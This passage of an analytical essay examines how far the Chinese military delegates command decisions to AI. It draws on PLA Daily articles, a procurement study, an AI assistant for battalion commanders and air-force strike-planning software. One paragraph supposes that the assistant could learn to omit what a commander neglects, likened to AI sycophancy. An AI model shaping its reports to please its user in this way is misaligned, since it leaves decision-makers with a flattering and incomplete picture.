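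The reply shows that much of the arrangement can work. People can design the rules and still have the final say on whether a mission starts, how much damage it may do and when it must pause, but if they also have the final say on each target, they lose the speed for which they delegated the decision.

### How far the other articles go

Few of the other 2026 texts clearly go as far as this one. The 14 July PLA Daily article on making a "leap" in intelligentized command and control opens with the claim that a fierce and complicated battlefield requires command to become intelligentized too. That is a call for better command systems, which is compatible with a commander approving every shot or none.

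On 24 October an article in PLA Daily on the trend of military intelligentization began by citing Friedrich Engels, who wrote that technical progress forces changes in the way armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. Applied to AI, this would suggest that generals may have to delegate decisions to machines even if they don't want to. Engels was discussing the rifle and the Franco-Prussian War, in which soldiers under fire scattered into loose lines although their officers wanted them in columns. Some decisions did pass to lower ranks, and armies later trained sergeants and junior officers to make them, so the example supports decentralised command better than it supports command by machines.

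According to the UDN report that quotes Chieh on PLA drones, a PLA Daily article of 23 April argued that the conflict between the United States and Iran had made a transition to AI combat technology unavoidable. It recommended concentrating on situational awareness, which gives a commander a better picture and leaves him to act on it. Like Dong Jianmin in 2019, its author cited the urgency of AI warfare to call for technology that helps humans make decisions.

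The paper had used bolder phrasing in February 2020, when an article contrasted informatized war, with "people in the loop", with intelligentized war, with "data in the loop" (PLA Daily, 2020). The passage is about reconnaissance, where its author wanted machines to clean data and recognise patterns with people assisting. It gives little indication of who would order an attack, although "data in the loop" sounds as though data would replace the commander.

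In another PLA Daily article that May (2020), the author warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategy. Once a war began, AI might immediately pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plan rapid strikes on them, so each side would be tempted to attack first. Armies might adopt unreliable AI anyway, because no great power would risk falling behind, a situation the author compared to the prisoner's dilemma. Sheng, Liang and Song repeat the worry about competition but also treat it as a reason to press ahead. Rules made in advance could address part of the 2020 warning, for example by putting missile silos off limits, but they would not remove the fear that an enemy's machines had no such rule.

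The most authoritative author to recommend automated decisions in 2026 was Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, who wrote in the Academy's journal, *China Military Science*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA described his article in August, in what appears to be a translation of a Bloomberg report. Zhu wanted the PLA to collect enormous amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce the best plans, and AI should automate decisions in real time. His recommendation was stronger than the November authors' "may", and he was a general writing in a more serious publication.

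It is less clear what he wanted to automate. Real-time decisions include both changing a jammer's frequency and firing a missile. The report gives no examples and does not specify the level of command or the officer's role. The wording was also translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, and the PLA long used "command automation" (指挥自动化) as its ordinary name for computerised command networks, in which people made the decisions. If Zhu used that vocabulary, he may have meant something less dramatic than the translation suggests. Even if he meant machines that act without approval, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended in a second article in the same issue that people and machines decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

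## What the PLA buys and tests

The PLA's equipment purchases and trials are better evidence of what it is prepared to do than Zhu's article, because they take money and soldiers' time. The evidence is patchy, though, because the PLA keeps its most important programmes secret. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research institute NBR, warns that outsiders can't accurately measure how far AI has spread through Chinese forces, and places AI-enabled battlefield command on a "distant" horizon.

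### Nine thousand requests for bids

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Georgetown centre CSET, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The PLA published these requests between January 2023 and December 2024, partly to attract firms that had never worked for it. The researchers found them with keyword searches and a language model, used a language model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

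The report covers command, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. One PLA buyer wanted software to help operational-level commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Others wanted tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines by their sound, or swap the faces of people in a video.

The researchers did not count how many requests were for decision support and how many for autonomous action, because some requests were too vague and others combined several tasks. A count would also have been misleading, because the researchers largely set aside robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work and found no requests for major weapons systems. Decision support would therefore be prominent in this sample even if the PLA were spending far more on autonomous weapons through other channels.

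The targeting requests are more informative, because Probasco and colleagues compare them with the six steps of an attack in American practice.

| Step | What PLA buyers asked for |
|---|---|
| Find the target, fix its position and track it | Most of the targeting requests |
| Choose a weapon and the moment to use it | Some command systems that could pass data quickly from sensors to weapons |
| Engage the target | Help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter, and for torpedoes in homing |
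| Assess the damage | A few requests |

The first row is little evidence of whether machines will have authority to attack, because an army needs to find ships whether an officer or a machine then decides to sink them. A missile that separates a ship from clutter makes a choice of its own, but only after somebody has launched it. The request that most strongly suggests machine authority was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. If one officer ran them all and each aircraft needed one decision a minute, she would have about three-quarters of a second per decision, so the aircraft would have to make most decisions themselves. But those decisions might only concern spacing and routes.

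Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. A request shows only that some PLA unit wanted to try something, not that the product worked or that troops received it. Other scholars will struggle to check the findings because the documents are no longer online and the report cites none of them individually.

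The same researchers wrote *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026) for the magazine Foreign Affairs, using three years of requests. They include robots in this article and also report that the PLA is prototyping AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, and is developing drone swarms that coordinate attacks. They don't specify whether an officer would approve each strike. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed "autonomous decision-making systems" among the findings, although the article describes technologies that "assist and accelerate" decisions.

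The researchers also want Washington to buy military technology faster, and McFaul and Bresnick used the procurement documents to support restrictions on chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. These policy goals give the researchers some reason to emphasise the PLA's ambition, but they are candid about the limits of their sample.

### An assistant for battalion commanders

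Two Chinese papers also treat command software as advisory. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for a computer to recommend a plan by searching options, reasoning or learning from data. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force that also answers to the Central Military Commission) developed a military language model for planning tasks and "auxiliary decision-making". They also extended it to coordinating crewed and unmanned platforms, so similar software could one day pass orders to machines.

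In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a narrower tool, an assistant for battalion commanders built by a team linked to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026), an article in the Peruvian newspaper La República, the assistant combines a language model with a changing map of the battlefield. Its main task is to identify "critical information requirements", the things a commander doesn't know that could decide whether his operation succeeds.

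The team tested the software in a simulated amphibious landing against five military experts. According to Digi24, a Romanian news channel, the experts had served for an average of twelve years and had researched amphibious warfare. As the landing force moved inland, the software detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. It compared the movement with military doctrine and found that nobody had reported the location of the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. Within seconds it marked the gap as urgent and recommended sending reconnaissance units to look for them.

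Software that only recommends does the work of a good staff officer. The commander still has to choose between sending scouts, waiting for more information and pressing on at some risk, and he decides what to attack once the scouts report. "AI commander" is therefore the wrong name for such software, even if its recommendations are excellent and he usually follows them.

La República, however, writes that the system automatically "assigned" the reconnaissance units. If so, the software made a small command decision about where to look. Digi24 uses the word "recommended", and iHLS, an Israeli technology site, describes a digital assistant that does not replace human leadership. "Recommended" fits better, because the tool's main function is to list what the commander needs to find out.

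### What the 43 per cent measures

The reports give the same figure, 43 per cent, but differ on what the researchers compared. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. Digi24 says this too, but later says the command team acted 43 per cent faster than before. The second comparison, between people who have the software and people who don't, matters more for an AI meant to assist commanders.

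"43 per cent faster" could mean two things. A ten-minute task could now take 43 per cent less time (5.7 minutes), or the team could work at 1.43 times its old rate and finish in about seven minutes. La República reports that response times to critical situations fell by almost half. If that figure comes from the same measurement, the first meaning is more likely.

A gain of this size doesn't require the machine to decide anything. Suppose a battalion takes 20 minutes to complete Boyd's loop, and the assistant speeds up only the collection and interpretation of reports:

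| Step | Minutes without the assistant | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6 | 2.4 |
| Orient | 8 | 3 |
| Decide | 4 | 4 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| Whole loop | 20 | 11.4 |

The loop is 43 per cent shorter, but the commander spends as long on his decision as before. He could even use some of the time saved to think longer.

The other widely quoted figure, more than 90 per cent, comes from tests with disrupted communications. Digi24 describes it as accuracy in recalling vital data, and The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. These may be different measurements. Suppose ten of forty messages matter. If the software finds nine of the ten, its *recall* is 90 per cent. If nine of every ten messages it flags matter, its *precision* is 90 per cent. Software that flagged all forty would have perfect recall but would filter nothing out. Even with 90 per cent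 recall, the commander still misses one important message in ten.

The designers admit to a "cold start" problem, in which the system lacks a baseline for a commander who is new or has no recorded history of decisions. This suggests that it uses a commander's past choices to judge what he needs to know. If so, it might also learn to leave out what he neglects. A commander who never asks about reserves, for example, might get an assistant that seldom mentions them. That would resemble the sycophancy described by Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The team trained the system for coastal fighting and has not tested it in cities or mountains.

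It is unclear whether battalions already use the system. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* reproduces the South China Morning Post's headline and an opening sentence in which the PLA has "reportedly" deployed it. La República reports both that China is testing the system and that it already runs inside command platforms, while The Defense Post mentions only testing. Several of these outlets were relaying the same newspaper story, so they don't independently confirm deployment. An experiment or a limited trial is more likely, because one simulated landing and five experts are thin grounds for issuing software to every battalion.

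Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that an earlier Post story misread a PLA paper and linked a Chinese chatbot to a military AI that did not exist. According to Pekingnology, the researchers had only asked commercial chatbots a question and received an answer. The April story is much more detailed, but its figures deserve caution until a specialist checks them against the Chinese paper.

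### From planning air strikes to carrying them out

The air force appears to be further along with a larger system. In August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed strike-planning software developed by a team under Deng Jianping at an air force base. Global Times, a Party newspaper, reported that the software had passed its final live-fire test, in which missiles and bombs hit their assigned targets. The air force then used it to synchronise more than 100 tactical units in a large exercise, and has since used it in several missions.

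Commanders planning such an attack may have to choose among hundreds of targets, coordinate dozens of formations and arrange successive waves. With only ten formations and ten targets, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign each formation a different target. With twenty of each, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Planners therefore have good reason to use a computer, even when they have plenty of time.

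Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator quoted by Global Times, called the result "AI-assisted computation and planning". He described software that can match targets to weapons and set the order of attack. This gives it a lot of influence, because an officer who reviews a plan for 100 units can check that no hospital is on the list but can't easily tell whether a slightly slower plan would have risked fewer aircrews. The conditions are still very different from those in Chen Hanghui's singularity, since planners can do much of this work before take-off, when an officer has time to ask for changes.

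The live-fire test is also weaker evidence for the software than it looks. Bombs that hit their targets show that the aircraft, crews and weapons worked. The report doesn't compare the software's plan with how a human staff's plan would have performed in the same exercise, so the quality of the planning can't be judged. CCTV made the series for Army Day, so it had no reason to broadcast a failure.

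The same programme showed an early-warning aircraft "independently" directing an engagement amid decoys and electronic interference and guiding other aircraft to a command post. Early-warning aircraft carry human controllers, so "independently" probably means that the controllers worked without help from the ground, not that the aircraft was autonomous.

Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System comes closer to fighting by itself. In New America's *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (2025), Peter Singer and Tye Graham describe a PLA exercise in which the system sent out drones and used their data to model the battlefield. It then tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and executed follow-up strikes. Those steps cover all of Boyd's loop. Defense One describes the system as an example of capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight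 and machine execution".

The account leaves out whether anybody approved the strikes. An officer may have confirmed each target on a screen, approved one plan for the whole attack, or only switched the system on. The drones would have flown the same way in each case, so footage of the exercise would not show which happened. Machines may therefore have chosen and attacked targets unaided, but the account does not establish that they did. The air force exercise is even weaker evidence of this, because its software planned the attack and crews flew many of the aircraft shown.

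### Software for officers the leadership distrusts

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems for better information and faster staff work, as most militaries do, but also to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. They put this more strongly in the Foreign Affairs article, writing that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to weak and inexperienced officers. FPRI had made a related argument in 2025, describing computer wargames, predictive modelling and algorithmic planning as substitutes for combat experience.

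"Compensate" and "substitute" can describe quite different arrangements. If a brigade commander has never fought, software could remind him about missing reserves and leave him to act. It could also give his superiors such a clear view of his brigade that they direct his battalions themselves, or it could issue the orders. The procurement requests contain plenty to support the first arrangement. They offer some support for the second, because Probasco and colleagues note that such tools can centralise command, and Kania had described senior PLA officers bypassing headquarters long before language models. The documents the researchers report describe little that would put software in the third role.

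A request for software also doesn't show why the buyer wants it. A general who trusted his officers completely might still want them to have a submarine detector. Evidence for the claim about distrust has to come from elsewhere, such as the PLA's own complaints about commanders who can't judge a situation and the leadership's treatment of its generals.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, were under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law. Xi had appointed six other members to the Commission in 2022, and had now lost five of them. By August, when Lim described the damage, only Zhang Shengmin remained, who had spent his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. The post of Joint Staff chief was vacant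 for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had a permanent holder and that acting or provisional officers filled nearly half.

Xi's reasons for removing Zhang and Liu are uncertain. Some analysts believe the two men had disagreed with him about how fast the PLA could modernise. Xi could have filled the Commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee, so Lim infers that he finds the vacancies acceptable, either because he values loyalty more than a full Commission or because he now runs operations through his personal staff. Joel Wuthnow regards the disruption as temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials may have too little standing to restrain Xi.

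Lim attributes both the purge and the PLA's interest in AI to Xi's desire for control over an army whose competence he doubts. This is plausible, but the requests in the Georgetown report come from 2023 and 2024, so the purge of January 2026 can't have caused them. At most, both came from an older distrust. The software also doesn't fill the vacancies left by the purge, since an assistant that helps a battalion commander find enemy reserves doesn't replace a man who could tell Xi that the PLA wasn't ready for a war.

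### Whether PLA Daily's view is an obstacle

Lim doubts that AI can make up for the missing commanders, partly because PLA Daily has insisted for years that authority and responsibility stay with the commander. He argues that if the leadership is replacing commanders with AI, it is imposing the policy on a military that has publicly taken the opposite view.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. PLA Daily's position is about who holds authority, while Probasco and colleagues mostly write about where good judgement comes from. A weak commander could take nearly all his ideas from software and still sign every order, which would be consistent with PLA Daily's position and also compensate for his weakness. The two views conflict only if "alternatives" to officers means software that gives orders in their place.

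The newspaper is also unlikely to hold Xi back, because it belongs to the Commission he chairs. If he decided to give machines more authority, its editors could begin printing articles in favour within a week. Officers might still resist by ignoring the software or using it only for show. Eight years of articles telling them that command belongs to people would give them respectable arguments for doing so, but Lim's evidence perhaps supports no more than that.

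### Fear and false reports

Lim's second reason concerns data and doesn't depend on what PLA Daily prints. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. In the same magazine as Lim, Rob Pierce had predicted scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye argued that officers had stopped passing honest assessments upwards. Lim adds that the same false reports will go into the software meant to correct for poor human judgement.

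Suppose ten battalions have 30 tanks each, and a planned attack needs 240. Their commanders report that 90 per cent of the tanks (270) are ready, but only 60 per cent (180) are. Planning software will calculate that the attack is feasible with 30 tanks to spare, and the force will arrive 60 short. The software's arithmetic is correct, so testing the algorithm won't reveal the fault. If engineers also train a new model on these reports, it may predict that battalions can get ready faster than any real battalion does.

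A human staff with the same figures would make the same mistake, so this alone is not a reason to prefer people. Lim argues that software makes things worse because a false figure seems more certain when it comes from an automated system. Experience may also matter, since a general who has known the ten commanders for years might guess which of them exaggerate. The purge has removed some of the men most likely to know this.

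Lim considers the problem most serious for decision-support tools that rely on readiness, logistics and personnel reports. Targeting software, image recognition and submarine tracking depend mainly on sensors rather than on people who might misreport to protect their careers. Much of what the PLA asked for in the Georgetown sample is therefore fairly safe. The air force's strike planner is probably somewhere in the middle, since it needs target locations, which sensors can provide, and the number of aircraft fit to fly, which ground crews report. The PLA could rely less on such reports by recording engine hours or fuel use automatically, although officers determined to deceive might tamper with those records as well.

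An enemy can corrupt data from outside too. Some of the tools the PLA requested would read news and social media, and according to the Foreign Affairs article, an adversary could flood these with false signals and cause an unintended escalation. PLA Daily's writers discuss enemy deception freely. They also write about fabricated data, a term that Lim found six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But they don't trace bad military data to the fear that the purges created.

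The leadership knows that units fake their results. Lim points to new disciplinary rules from late 2025, in which the Commission told units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. He offers two explanations for the gap in PLA Daily. Its writers may not have seen the connection with AI, or they may be unable to print it because it would blame Xi. He argues that an army can't work on a problem it can't name in its own press. That goes too far if officers can discuss the problem in classified reports, though an officer writing one would still have to tell his superiors that the purge was making their information worse.
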